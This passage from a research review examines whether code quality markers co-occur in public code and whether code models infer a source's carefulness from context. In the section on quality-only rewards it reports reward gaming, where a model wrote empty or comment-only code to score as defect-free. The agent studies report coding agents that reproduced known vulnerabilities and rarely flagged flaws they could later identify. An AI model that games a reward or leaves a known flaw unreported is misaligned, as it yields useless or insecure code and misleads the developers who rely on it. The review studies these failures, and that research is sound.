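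Neither agile nor DevOps had a statistically significant effect on the number of bugs, vulnerabilities or code smells (signs of poor design) that SonarQube reported. Together, they accounted for about 7% of the variation in code smells, 7% in bugs and 4% in vulnerabilities. The paper's abstract nevertheless suggests that combining the two is associated with more code smells. This is weak evidence of harm, because the comparison doesn't adjust for project size and one of the four groups contained only three projects. The same data show an effect of size, since projects with more contributors had more code smells in total but slightly fewer per line.

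### More reported vulnerabilities may mean more scrutiny

The OpenSSF Scorecard tool rates GitHub projects from 0 to 10 on up to 18 security practices, such as reviewing changes and running static analysis. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) found that packages with higher total scores had more reported vulnerabilities in npm and PyPI, the main public package collections for JavaScript and Python. The practices explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in vulnerability counts.

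This would contradict the idea that good security practice and secure code go together if reports captured every vulnerability, but they include only the ones people have found. Suppose two packages each contain ten vulnerabilities. If researchers examine the first closely and find eight, but pay little attention to the second and find only one, the first looks eight times worse even though the code is equally insecure. Zahan and colleagues found that a published security policy was one of the most important practices for predicting vulnerability counts. This file typically tells people how to report a vulnerability, so it could easily lead to more reports without making the code any worse.

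Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, re-examined the question using about 146,000 npm packages, compared with 2,422 packages in the earlier study. They adjusted for size, age, downloads, developer activity and number of dependencies. They also used propensity score matching, which compares projects that are similar in these respects but differ in their security practices. This time, higher total scores were associated with fewer open vulnerabilities and faster updates.

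Zahan and Williams attribute the earlier result to the small sample and incomplete vulnerability data. The change in what they counted may also matter. The earlier study counted reported vulnerabilities, while the later one counted those still open, including those in a project's dependencies. A careful project could attract many reports but fix them quickly, and so do well only on the second count. The newer result is therefore good evidence that these practices go with fewer known, unfixed vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence that developers in such projects write safer code in the first place.

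Code review, active maintenance and a few other practices were strongly associated with the security outcomes, but the direction of the association varied by outcome. A higher total score seemed to predict faster repair of vulnerable dependencies in an ordinary regression, but the matched comparison suggested that this depended on other characteristics of the projects.

Little of this may appear directly in a code model's training data. For instance, branch protection, a GitHub setting that restricts how people can change a project's main version, doesn't appear in the code. It can contribute to transfer only if the code in projects that use it is recognisably different.

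### Stars are a poor guide

*An Empirical Investigation of the Security Weaknesses in Open-Source Projects* (2024) used a static analyzer to check 150 projects written in C#, C++ and Java. Older projects and those with more recorded changes had more detected weaknesses, though age and the number of changes probably partly reflect the amount of code. Stars and forks (copies that other users make of a project) made little difference, so the study gives little support for using stars to find good projects, as researchers and corpus builders often do.

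Correlations between popularity measures can also be misleading. In *Preliminary study*, Safiullina, Gumerov and colleagues collected 81 measures of activity and popularity for 732 repositories. The number of forks and the average number of forks per day had an ordinary correlation of 0.96 but a rank correlation of only 0.1. Much of the difference came from one project with more than 17,000 forks. Many of the other high correlations were between two measures of the same thing, such as the numbers of releases and release tags. None of the 81 measures assessed the code itself, so the correlations don't show whether good qualities occur together.

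### How selection changes the correlation

Most of these studies sampled popular or active projects, which could make the associations look weaker than they are in public code as a whole. In the invented two-source data, 30% of functions came from well-maintained projects, and the correlation between security and documentation was 0.30. If 95% of the sampled functions came from well-maintained projects, the correlation would fall to 0.12, even though neither kind of project had changed. The low correlations in Khatami and Zaidman's sample could have a similar cause.

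The correlation between debt and security in Apostolidis and colleagues' data also depends on which projects are included. It was −0.336 among projects with little debt, but only −0.064 among those with more. They call the second figure statistically significant, but with roughly 200 projects in the group, a correlation that small is hard to tell from zero.

Selecting code by a combined quality score can even reverse a correlation. This is Berkson's paradox, named after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital data in 1946. Here are the 1,000 functions from the two-source example again:

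| | Documented | Undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 258 | 192 |
| Insecure | 152 | 398 |

Suppose a filter gives each function one point for being secure and one for being documented, then deletes every function with no points. This removes the 398 functions in the bottom right cell and leaves the other three cells unchanged.

After filtering, 57.3% of secure functions are still documented, but so is every remaining insecure function, because the filter deleted the undocumented ones. The correlation between security and documentation has gone from 0.30 to −0.40. Across the filtered data, 68% of functions are documented, so a model trained on it should predict documentation less often for secure functions than for functions overall. According to the co-occurrence explanation, training this model toward security would make docstrings rarer.

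A milder filter has a smaller effect. Deleting 100 of those 398 functions leaves a correlation of 0.24, and deleting 285 brings it to about zero. The effect also depends on what the filter measures. If it deleted half of the undocumented functions regardless of their security, the correlation would stay at 0.30. The reversal happens because the filter can keep an insecure function if it is well documented, or an undocumented one if it is secure.

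### What filtering does to pretraining data

Companies and research groups usually filter public code before training a model on it. Filtering can change how strongly two quality markers are associated, so a figure measured on GitHub may not apply to the model's training data.

Filtering by stars is the simplest method. SantaCoder, a small code model released in 2023, got worse at writing code when it was trained only on repositories with at least five stars. The evaluation measured coding performance, so it doesn't show how the filter affected the association between markers. If stars have as little to do with security weaknesses as *An Empirical Investigation* suggests, a star filter may remove a lot of code without making the remainder much more secure.

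Other developers use a language model to judge quality. For Seed-Coder, ByteDance had a model score files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, then removed low-scoring files. Hugging Face built Stack-Edu by keeping files that a classifier rated as educational. A combined score like Seed-Coder's could weaken the associations among the qualities it covers, because good readability can offset poor modularity. The score does not include security, so the association between security and documentation might survive. But the model might also give files with unsafe queries lower readability scores, and the filter would then select for security too. Testing this would require measuring the associations before and after filtering.

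Code written by language models could also change the pattern. Suppose a model documents 90% of its functions but makes only half of them secure, with no relation between the two. If a corpus contained 1,000 of these functions alongside the 1,000 in the table, the correlation between security and documentation would drop from 0.30 to 0.18, and docstrings would be a weaker sign of a careful author. These numbers are invented too, but Kadam found that models often write working code that is insecure. If models already show transfer between qualities, their code could instead strengthen the association for the next model that trains on it.

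A model's developers would need to measure associations between quality markers in the filtered corpus to predict transfer well, because filtering could strengthen a weak association found on GitHub or remove a strong one.

### Speed and the other missing pairs

The largest gap in this evidence concerns efficiency. The co-occurrence explanation makes a distinctive prediction if readable or secure code tends to be slow, but checking whether such code is slow requires measuring speed alongside readability or security in the same code.

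Zolduoarrati, Licorish and Stanger (2026) come close to answering this question in *Geographic Variation in Stack Overflow Code Quality*. They checked code from answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, for problems with reliability, readability, performance and security. In all five programming languages they studied, readability problems were the most common, followed by reliability, performance and security. This ranking doesn't show whether the problems occur in the same pieces of code. Their regional comparisons don't show this either, since people in one state could write some readable answers and some fast ones without any single answer being both.

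Another difficulty is that detected security problems are rare. In an earlier study of Java answers, each piece of code had an average of 10.5 readability violations and 0.5 performance violations, but only 0.01 security violations. At that rate, 10,000 pieces of code would contain about 100 security violations, which leaves little data for estimating how security varies with anything else.

The table below lists the main pairs. A positive association means the two good qualities or practices tend to occur together, and "unmeasured" means none of the studies above measured the pair directly. The table excludes correlations between the average scores of different models, which are a separate matter.

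| Pair | Association | Evidence and main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Low technical debt and few security warnings | Positive, weak across projects | Apostolidis and colleagues; popular Java projects only |
| Small, simple files and no known security bug | Positive | Diouf and colleagues; file size not held fixed |
| Test coverage and code review | Positive, weak | Khatami and Zaidman; sensitive to extreme projects |
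| Static analysis and continuous integration | Positive, weak | Khatami and Zaidman; size and age not controlled |
| Security practices and few open vulnerabilities | Positive | Zahan and Williams; may partly reflect faster repairs |
| Test coverage and static analysis | Near zero | Khatami and Zaidman; coverage known for 310 projects |
| Test coverage and continuous integration | Near zero | Khatami and Zaidman; coverage known for 310 projects |
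| Test coverage and few bugs after release | Absent or unclear | Kochhar and colleagues, as cited by Khatami and Zaidman |
| Agile or DevOps practice and few SonarQube warnings | No significant relation | Barros and colleagues; 57 projects, size not controlled |
| Many stars and few security weaknesses | Near zero | *An Empirical Investigation of the Security Weaknesses in Open-Source Projects*; 150 projects |
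| Low technical debt and few misused-functionality warnings | Negative | Apostolidis and colleagues; one category of warning |
| Security practices and few reported vulnerabilities | Negative | Zahan and colleagues; may reflect greater scrutiny |
| Safe database queries and docstrings | Unmeasured | – |
| Input validation and unit tests | Unmeasured | – |
| Readable or idiomatic code and speed | Unmeasured | – |
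| Security and speed | Unmeasured | – |

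## Do code models infer the quality of their source from context?

If a code model estimates what kind of project it is reading, the code already in a file should affect the quality of what it writes next. Researchers can test this without fine-tuning by changing the surrounding code and comparing the model's output. Most of these experiments vary and measure the same marker. For instance, models write more bugs after seeing bugs, and more injectable queries after seeing injectable queries. But this could be same-marker copying, where a model repeats a nearby pattern without estimating anything about its source.

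If a model infers the type of source from context, this should affect more than the qualities visible in that context. For example, a model that takes a file's poor names and missing docstrings as signs of a neglected project should also write less secure queries. The co-occurrence explanation depends on models inferring one quality from another in this way, and few studies have tested whether they do.

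### Bugs in the prompt

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI code model, on 158 short Python problems. Before each problem, they placed three other problems with solutions that were either all correct or all subtly wrong, with errors such as counting one step too many. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs helped only a little.

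The examples came from different problems, so Codex could rarely have repeated a bug exactly. The result therefore goes beyond literal copying, although it concerns only correctness. Chen and colleagues considered whether the bugs had confused the model, but thought this unlikely because GitHub contains plenty of code with similar mistakes. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes the widening gap to imitation. Buggy code in the pretraining data is probably followed by more buggy code, so a model that predicts the data better will also reproduce this pattern more faithfully. This explanation applies the co-occurrence mechanism to one quality, but it assumes that bugs occur together in the data rather than measuring how often they do.

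A much larger drop in performance probably has a different cause. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave four small models the beginning of a function with an oddity, such as a reversed comparison, that made the usual ending wrong. On one set of problems, the success rate fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3%. The models did better with no starting code (4–9%). In some cases, they wrote the same ending they would have written after a normal beginning. These failures came from not adjusting to the oddity, which is almost the opposite of imitating a careless author.

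### One query, sixteen changes

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of cue. They had GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, complete a function that removes an email address from a database. They then changed the prompt in sixteen ways and counted the completions vulnerable to SQL injection. The table shows the most relevant results.

| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable completions |
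|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Another function with a safe query | 0 of 18 |
| Another function with an injectable query | 17 of 18 |
| Developer of a very popular library named as author | 4 of 25 |
| Hammond Pearce named as author | 11 of 24 |
| Database login details read from environment variables | 8 of 25 |
| Tabs instead of spaces | 9 of 25 |
| Misspelled names and comments | 13 of 23 |
| Function's comment removed | 13 of 25 |
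| Comment asks for a secure method | 10 of 25 |

A nearby query, which is a same-marker cue, had by far the largest effect. Among the cross-marker cues, misspellings raised the share of vulnerable completions from 24% to 57%, as we would expect if the model inferred a source type. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time in a single comparison, so one such result among sixteen isn't surprising. Completions were also safer under the library developer's name than under Pearce's, but neither rate differs clearly from the rate with no name. Removing the comment left Copilot without a description of the task, so that result could reflect missing information.

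Pearce and colleagues had already suggested something close to the co-occurrence explanation. They proposed that reading login details from environment variables, a good practice, improved Copilot's code in a different set of tasks because good practices tend to appear together. But the same change did not help with the SQL query. All of these figures come from variations on one prompt and one early version of Copilot. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) found that a later version wrote safer code in some of Pearce's other scenarios.

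### Agents that copy flaws from a repository

Current models still reproduce nearby flaws, sometimes at high rates. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which are models that can open files, edit code and run commands. They built 20 pairs of tasks from five C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. In each task, they deleted code at the site of a known memory flaw and asked the agent to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other.

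The share of secure implementations was lower in the second version for all five agents, by 25 to 49 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. In one task, it read a similar function in another file and included a length check only when that function had one.

Sun and colleagues also asked three of the agents to write 96 small web applications in folders next to finished ones, which the agents didn't need for the task. Compared with having no neighbouring applications, insecure neighbours lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4.

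*SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in code models with its own experiments, found no significant copying. It gave six slightly older models one of 200 functions in either its vulnerable or its patched form, then had them write code. The vulnerable form increased flaws by only 1.0% to 5.5%. The statistical test may have missed a real effect because it treated the results for the two forms as unrelated instead of comparing them pair by pair. On average, about 48 flaws per model appeared only with the vulnerable form and 31 only with the patched one. One short function is also a weaker cue than a repository. In Sun and colleagues' web tasks, five neighbours had a larger effect than one.

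*Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that the assistants Copilot and Cursor introduced more defects when a file contained commented-out defective code. They also completed defects that were unfinished in the comments, so they weren't only copying exact text. Telling them to ignore the commented-out code reduced defects by at most 21.84%.

The misleading code may also come from outside the current file. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) left unsafe queries in a developer's recent edits and then requested a suggestion in code that used safe queries. Sun and colleagues cite this work as evidence that unsafe patterns can pass from the edit history into new suggestions.

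Other repeated bugs may have little to do with context. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on code that developers had once got wrong, and 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones. The models may have memorised these bugs during training. Kadam describes another ambiguous case, SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The code becomes more verbose and its structure worsens in most runs, but some of this could be because the programs grow.

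### Does one fault lead to a different one?

Sun and colleagues came close to testing cross-marker inference, but they compared different kinds of vulnerability rather than, say, naming and security. They placed each new web application next to applications whose flaws could not occur in it. They also told the agents to follow the existing style, an instruction that had strengthened copying in the other tests. If the agents had inferred a careless source from the insecure applications, the new application should have had more flaws of its own. The changes were small and differed in direction between the three agents.

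This is evidence against a strong source type, but not against a weak one. Each condition had at most 288 runs per agent, so a difference of two or three points would be hard to detect. The secure and insecure neighbours differed only by small patches, so an agent that judged its source by names or structure would have seen little difference. The agents also had a lot of training after pretraining, which could have weakened an effect present in the underlying models.

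The score also mixes security with correctness, because an application failed if it had any security flaw or gave any wrong result. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) avoids this problem by recording four outcomes: code that doesn't build, code that gives wrong results, code that works but is open to attack, and code that passes both kinds of test. A cross-marker study of security needs a separate count of code that works but is open to attack.

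Sun and colleagues also made the neighbours insecure in one way and secure in every other. The agents then wrote more flaws of the same kind, especially weak password protection, access to files outside the permitted folder, and cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. The frequency of other kinds of flaw changed little. This is clear evidence of copying but weaker evidence about source types, since a single lapse in otherwise secure code is only a weak sign of a careless author.

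In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) compared tidiness with correctness. They work at SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, and prepared six pairs of repositories that behaved identically but differed in tidiness. In one pair, SonarQube reported 94 problems in the tidier repository and 2,825 in the other. Claude Code, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in the tidier version and ten times in the messier one.

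In clean code, the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited, but it passed the hidden tests equally often in clean and untidy code. However, the tasks explicitly asked for working code, so the agent may have put in extra effort to produce it. Trivedi and Schmitt did not measure whether the new code was documented, tidy or secure. An inferred source type would be more likely to affect these qualities because the tasks did not request them.

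The wording of a request can also be a cue. For *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote 165 Python tasks at four levels of clarity, from an expert engineer's description to a novice's. Less clear descriptions led to more insecure code. This could be an inference from a careless request to careless code, but the vaguer descriptions also left out details about checking input and handling errors, so the models had less information about what the program needed.

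Experiments on naming would face a similar problem. If poor names led to insecure queries, the model might have inferred that the author was careless, or it might have misunderstood the code. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that confusing names make models worse at understanding code, even when the models are warned about them. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) found models more sensitive to changes in names and documentation than to changes in formatting. Checking that the program still gives correct results would help to separate these two explanations.

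Four studies include a comparison relevant to cross-marker inference: Pearce's, Sun's, Trivedi and Schmitt's, and Wang's. None was designed to test for a source type. The only support without an obvious alternative explanation is weak and comes from a few of Pearce's prompts. None of the four studies varied naming or documentation across many tasks and then measured security.

### Is there a general representation of quality?

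The context experiments above measured what models wrote, so even a reliable cross-marker effect would not show how a model produces it. For truthfulness, Joshi and colleagues used a linear probe to look for a shared signal in Alpaca's activations. A comparable test for code would be to train a probe to separate secure functions from insecure ones, then check whether it also separates documented functions from undocumented ones, or detects a kind of flaw absent from its training data. The functions would need to be similar in length and naming, or the probe might only detect long functions or words like "sanitize".

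Studies of vulnerability detection provide some indirect evidence. The six models in *SoK* scored only 0.61 to 0.66 out of 1 at identifying vulnerable C and C++ functions. Renaming parts of the code or adding fake safety checks changed many of their answers. These models seem to have relied partly on surface features, and a probe of their activations could easily rely on them too.

Newer agents are better at recognising specific flaws, at least in their own code. Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written, and the agents identified the relevant flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. But an agent can recognise a missing length check without representing security, or quality in general, as a single property.

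### Copying is compatible with concern

A careful engineer joining a project also usually adopts its indentation, naming and error handling, even if they prefer something else, because consistent code is easier to maintain. If none of the functions in a file has a docstring, leaving one out of a new function may be reasonable. So if a model writes fewer docstrings when the surrounding code has none, that is poor evidence that it lacks concern for quality.

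Even a missing safety check can be reasonable if another part of the program has already done it. Sun and colleagues ruled this out in their C and C++ tasks by running a known attack against both the original vulnerable code and the corrected version. The attack worked only on the vulnerable code, regardless of which examples the repository contained. Matching the repository's style is not a good reason to leave such a vulnerability, and an engineer who knowingly did so should at least mention it.

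The agents rarely warned about the flaw in their final messages. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of the vulnerable implementations, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did. When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents named a similarly vulnerable piece of code in about three quarters of cases. Those explanations may not reflect the real cause, and an agent asked to look for bugs may find problems it had not noticed while writing the code. Still, the agents could often find a flaw that they had neither avoided nor reported.

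In the web tasks, Sun and colleagues warned agents to be careful with existing code and not to bring in its bugs. Compared with an instruction to follow the existing style, the warning reduced both the harm from insecure neighbouring code and the benefit from secure neighbouring code. Agents that judged each pattern well on its merits would have kept more of the benefit. The warning may have made the agents rely less on the neighbouring code altogether.

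### A harmful flaw in excellent code

A better test would put a harmful marker, such as an injectable query, in otherwise excellent code and compare it with neglected code that does the same thing and contains the same query. The excellent file would have clear names, docstrings and tests. Researchers would then ask the model to add a function with a new database query to each file, without mentioning security.

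The invented two-source numbers give predictions for a file with five functions, one visibly insecure and four unrelated to security. If all five have docstrings, the probability that the file comes from a well-maintained project is over 99%, despite the flaw, and the next function should be secure about 80% of the time. If none has a docstring, that probability is close to zero, and the next function should be secure only about 30% of the time.

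| What drives the model | New query in the excellent file | New query in the neglected file |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the nearby query | Usually insecure | Usually insecure |
| Estimating the source type | Usually secure | Usually insecure |
| Concern for what the program needs | Secure | Secure |

A model concerned with security might still omit docstrings in the neglected file to match its style, but it would make the query safe in both files. A real model could also combine these tendencies, so the researcher would need versions of both files without the injectable query to measure the effect of copying.

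Sun and colleagues tested a single kind of flaw in neighbouring applications that otherwise worked correctly and were secure, which covers part of the excellent-file column. The agents still reproduced the flaw more often than they did with no neighbouring applications, as copying predicts. Testing whether the agents infer a type of source would require putting the same flaw in neglected applications as well.

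## When a model is trained toward one quality, what else changes?

Changing the code around a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but the training in the opening case does. The direct way to study the effects of such training is to train a model toward one quality and then measure the others, but researchers rarely measure the others. Of the 124 training studies in Kadam's October 2026 review, 114 measured whether the code still worked, but only 15 (12%) measured a quality dimension they had not targeted. The share was 11% across all 628 studies and 12% among the peer-reviewed ones.

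This review is a single-author preprint. A language model extracted the data, and Kadam checked its decisions. A colleague from the same company rechecked a sample and agreed with 86% of the entries, but with only 79% of those that recorded whether a quality had risen or fallen. The review's exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size couldn't turn 12% into a majority.

Correctness is the only quality besides the target that most studies report. The review contains 561 results in which a technique improved its target. Correctness also improved in 257 of these, stayed the same, fell or varied in 143, and was not reported in 161. The 257 improvements are weak evidence of transfer, because the counts include prompting and other methods as well as training, and because many of the techniques run tests as part of their procedure, which makes correctness a second target.

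### Training on tests and analyzer warnings

Kadam's own experiment measured all four dimensions on the same models. It used two open models from Google, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B, and trained each in three ways:

- fine-tuning on solutions that passed their tests and drew no analyzer warnings
- preference optimisation, which used pairs of working solutions and favoured the one with fewer warnings
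- reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing tests and drawing no warnings

When Kadam tested the trained models, each wrote four answers per task. A program discarded the answers that failed the examples in the task description, then chose the remaining answer with the lowest weighted count of warnings. Kadam applied the same procedure, called best-of-four sampling, to the untrained models, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of training.

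The table shows the results for reinforcement learning, which reduced warnings the most.

| Measure | 31B, one answer | 31B, best of four | 31B, trained, best of four | 26B, one answer | 26B, best of four | 26B, trained, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines (lower is better) | 26.52 | 19.23 | 12.93 | 28.89 | 20.65 | 13.96 |
| Programs with a security warning, % (lower is better) | 44.77 | 35.62 | 27.66 | 48.67 | 38.28 | 28.89 |
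| Cognitive complexity (lower is better) | 9.83 | 8.86 | 8.39 | 9.69 | 9.91 | 9.37 |
| Judge's rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.51 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 4.44 |
| CWEval, working and secure, % | 49.48 | 55.42 | 56.24 | 47.28 | 50.38 | 53.21 |
| BaxBench, working and secure, % | 32.97 | 40.11 | 38.18 | 30.17 | 37.06 | 38.51 |
| EvalPerf, efficiency | 78.11 | 80.84 | 78.86 | 73.43 | 76.97 | 79.07 |
| EffiBench-X, efficiency | 62.21 | 59.27 | 63.21 | 57.10 | 56.62 | 58.22 |
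| Mercury, efficiency | 78.62 | 72.28 | 75.52 | 75.45 | 72.43 | 69.59 |

The middle four rows don't depend on the analyzers used in training. Cognitive complexity measures how much nesting and how many jumps in control flow a reader has to follow. The judge is a language model that rates readability and maintainability. CWEval and BaxBench test whether a program both works and withstands attacks or passes security tests.

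Each of the three training methods was compared with best-of-four sampling on four measures and two models, for eight comparisons per method. For each method, seven of the eight differences were within the 95% margin of error. The exception was always the judge's rating of the 26B model, which rose after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but fell after preference optimisation. Ratings from a second judge, from another company, followed the same pattern. Human raters saw almost no effect. Their average ratings of the trained models were at most 0.07 points above best-of-four sampling on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

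Training greatly reduced the warnings it penalised, but the code was not clearly simpler or harder to attack. The security tests could have missed a moderate improvement, because the margin of error was about 4 points on BaxBench and 7 to 8 points on CWEval.

This isn't a clean test of transfer, because the training rewarded both maintainability and security. An improvement in security on BaxBench would have shown that the training's effect extended to a measure not used in training, but security would still have been a target. Documentation may have been a target too, because Pylint can report missing docstrings. Of the four dimensions, only efficiency was clearly untargeted.

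Efficiency did not change consistently. Three training methods, two models and three efficiency measures give 18 comparisons. Compared with a single answer from the untrained model, efficiency was clearly better in three and clearly worse in three. Compared with best-of-four sampling, it was better in four and worse in none. All four improvements came from the 31B model on EffiBench-X and Mercury, which measure running time. There was no clear change on EvalPerf, which counts the processor instructions a program executes. Kadam relies mainly on this measure because the running time of the same program can differ by 12% between two runs, while instruction counts vary by about 0.03%.

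Even a consistent change in efficiency would have been hard to interpret, because Kadam did not train a control copy of the models on neutral code.

### Speed when the target is something else

Kadam also ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, including ten that train the model. Of these, 22 targeted efficiency, 29 security and 15 maintainability. On EffiBench, all 22 efficiency techniques produced faster code than a single ordinary answer, but only 2 of the other 44 did.

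If the 44 techniques had no effect on speed, we might expect about half to produce slightly faster code by chance. Fewer did, which suggests that aiming at security or maintainability sometimes makes code slower. This would fit the co-occurrence explanation if careful code in the pretraining data also tends to be slow, but nobody has measured whether it does.

A simpler explanation is that validating input takes time, so safer programs may be slower whatever the model has learned about repositories. The 44 comparisons also aren't independent. They all use the same ordinary answers as the reference, so if those happened to run quickly, almost every technique would look slow. EffiBench relies on timing too, and Kadam found that only 9 of the 22 efficiency techniques improved EvalPerf's instruction-count score. Most of the 44 techniques change the prompt or revise the finished code without training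 the model, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of training.

There is even less evidence in the other direction, on whether training for efficiency affects security or readability. Kadam picked out ten leading training techniques, including Afterburner, which trains models to write faster code. None of the ten was first published with results for a quality it didn't target.

### Security training designed to avoid side effects

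Training for security alone should match the opening case most closely. In *Large Language Models for Code*, He and Vechev (2023) developed an early method called SVEN. It learns short sequences of vectors, called prefixes, that influence the model much as a prompt would, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. One prefix steers the model toward secure code and another toward insecure code.

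The training data were about 1,600 programs from GitHub changes that fixed a vulnerability, so each insecure version had a corrected counterpart. In one example, a function returned a user's text without checking it for malicious scripts, and the fix added one call that made the text safe.

On CodeGen, a code model with 2.7 billion parameters, the secure prefix raised the share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the insecure prefix lowered it to 36.8%. With either prefix, the model solved about the same share of ordinary programming problems as the original model.

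If the insecure prefix had made the model imitate a careless programmer, correctness should have fallen too, as it did when Codex was given buggy examples. But SVEN's design discourages this side effect. He and Vechev excluded unrelated edits from the training data and trained the prefixes to make the model favor secure or insecure code only in the parts of each program that the security fix changed. A penalty kept the model's predictions for the rest of the program close to the original ones.

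The penalty uses KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the untrained model would add a docstring to a certain function 41% of the time, and the security fix changes only a database query further down. If training raised that probability to 57%, the penalty would increase. The penalty therefore discourages transfer to documentation, at least in code like the training examples.

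SVEN learns its preference only from the changed code, so it also doesn't teach the model to omit docstrings when the corrected fragments lack them.

The results show that, with the penalty, the security of a model's code can change a great deal while its correctness stays about the same. They don't show what would happen without the penalty, and ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code can have much broader effects, such as emergent misalignment.

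Kadam describes several other security methods that concentrate training on the relevant parts of a program. Their developers reasoned that secure and insecure programs often differ in only a few tokens, so training on the whole program dilutes the signal. This may be good engineering, but it makes some of the best-known security methods poor places to look for transfer.

Other security training has preserved correctness less well. Kadam cites Wu and colleagues, who found that earlier security training methods often reduced scores by 14% to 54% on a measure that requires code to be both safe and correct. A model can therefore score higher on security alone while producing fewer usable programs.

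### A reward for quality alone

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning method called REAL. A detector checks each program for security or maintainability defects, and the quality reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 otherwise.

In early experiments, Yao and colleagues used this reward without testing whether the program worked. The model learned to write empty code or only comments, since neither contains a defect. A study that measured documentation by the share of lines with comments could have recorded the comment-only output as a large improvement.

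They then added a reward for the share of tests that a program passed:

total reward = α × quality reward + (1 − α) × share of tests passed.

Code that didn't run received −1 instead. If α is 0.5, a program that passes every test and has no security flaws scores 1. A program scores 0.5 if it passes every test but has a security flaw, or if it runs and has no flaws but fails every test. The tests therefore make useful code score higher than harmless code that does nothing, but they don't reward improvements in qualities that neither the tests nor the detector checks.

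Neither main explanation fits the early failure, because well-maintained repositories don't consist of empty files and an empty file doesn't meet anyone's needs. The simplest explanation is that producing empty files was an easy way to earn the reward. So even if a model has learned that good qualities tend to occur together, optimising strongly for one of them can produce code unlike anything in a good repository.

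Yao and colleagues trained models of three sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured security defects and test results on two sets of security tasks. On a third set, they measured test results and maintainability defects, such as missing type annotations (labels that state what kind of value a function expects). These measurements don't show whether training for security also led models to add type annotations. The same detector provided the reward and measured the outcome, so some of the gains may be specific to it.

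### Asking for a careful programmer

Prompts can suggest a kind of programmer without changing the model's weights, which makes them an easier comparison to run. In CodePromptEval, an experiment in Kadam's review, models were prompted to act as someone who follows good practices for maintainability. The resulting code had lower complexity and fewer signs of poor design, but it was slightly less likely to be correct. Adding worked examples to the prompt increased correctness, but also increased the number of signs of poor design.

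These results suggest that models treat correctness and maintainability as at least partly separate, since a single source type that covered every good quality should have improved both. However, the prompt named maintainability, so a model might have traded correctness for it to follow the instruction.

Asking a model for better code doesn't reliably produce it, even on the quality that the prompt names. In Kadam's own experiments, four models had one attempt at each task, and an instruction to write good code raised maintainability warnings on all four by 4 to 7 per thousand lines. The programs were also 9% to 14% longer.

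### Capability and default quality

In the comparison of thirteen current models mentioned earlier, Kadam used one answer per task and calculated how closely each quality measure correlated with the models' success in recent programming contests.

| Quality measure | Correlation with contest pass rate |
|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | −0.96 |
| Judge's rating of maintainability | 0.90 |
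| Security warnings per 1,000 lines | −0.97 |
| CWEval, working and secure | 0.95 |
| BaxBench, working and secure | 0.97 |
| EvalPerf, efficiency | 0.22 |
| Mercury, efficiency | 0.15 |

A negative correlation with warnings is good, so stronger models wrote tidier and safer code. They did not reliably write faster code.

Some of these correlations are probably higher than the underlying relations. BaxBench and CWEval count only programs that work, so a model that solves more tasks will tend to score higher even if it is no better at security. The models also fall into two groups, with three solving 22% to 28% of the contest problems and the other ten solving 41% to 70%. A gap like this can produce a high correlation even if there is little relation within either group.

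Capability may not be the cause either. Companies that build stronger models may also spend more on filtering their training data and on training for security and style. If so, these qualities improved because developers targeted them.

The efficiency result looks different on larger tasks. Two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, measure how well coding agents can make existing software run faster. Scores on them correlated with general coding ability in real repositories at 0.95 and 0.98. So more capable models seem better at writing fast code when asked, even though they don't write faster code by default. A training method could therefore change either a model's ability to produce a quality or its tendency to produce it unasked.

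Greater capability is a poor explanation for the fall in warnings in Kadam's Gemma experiment. Reinforcement learning reduced maintainability warnings by about 6 per thousand lines, but the contest pass rate fell by about 1 point on each Gemma model, well within the margin of error. The untrained gpt-oss-120b had 29.2 warnings per thousand lines and solved 21.9% of the contest problems, while Claude Opus 5.5 had 21.4 and solved 69.8%. If warnings and capability were related at the same rate in the Gemma models, a reduction of 6 warnings would correspond to a rise of nearly 40 points in the pass rate.

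### Why another study found no link

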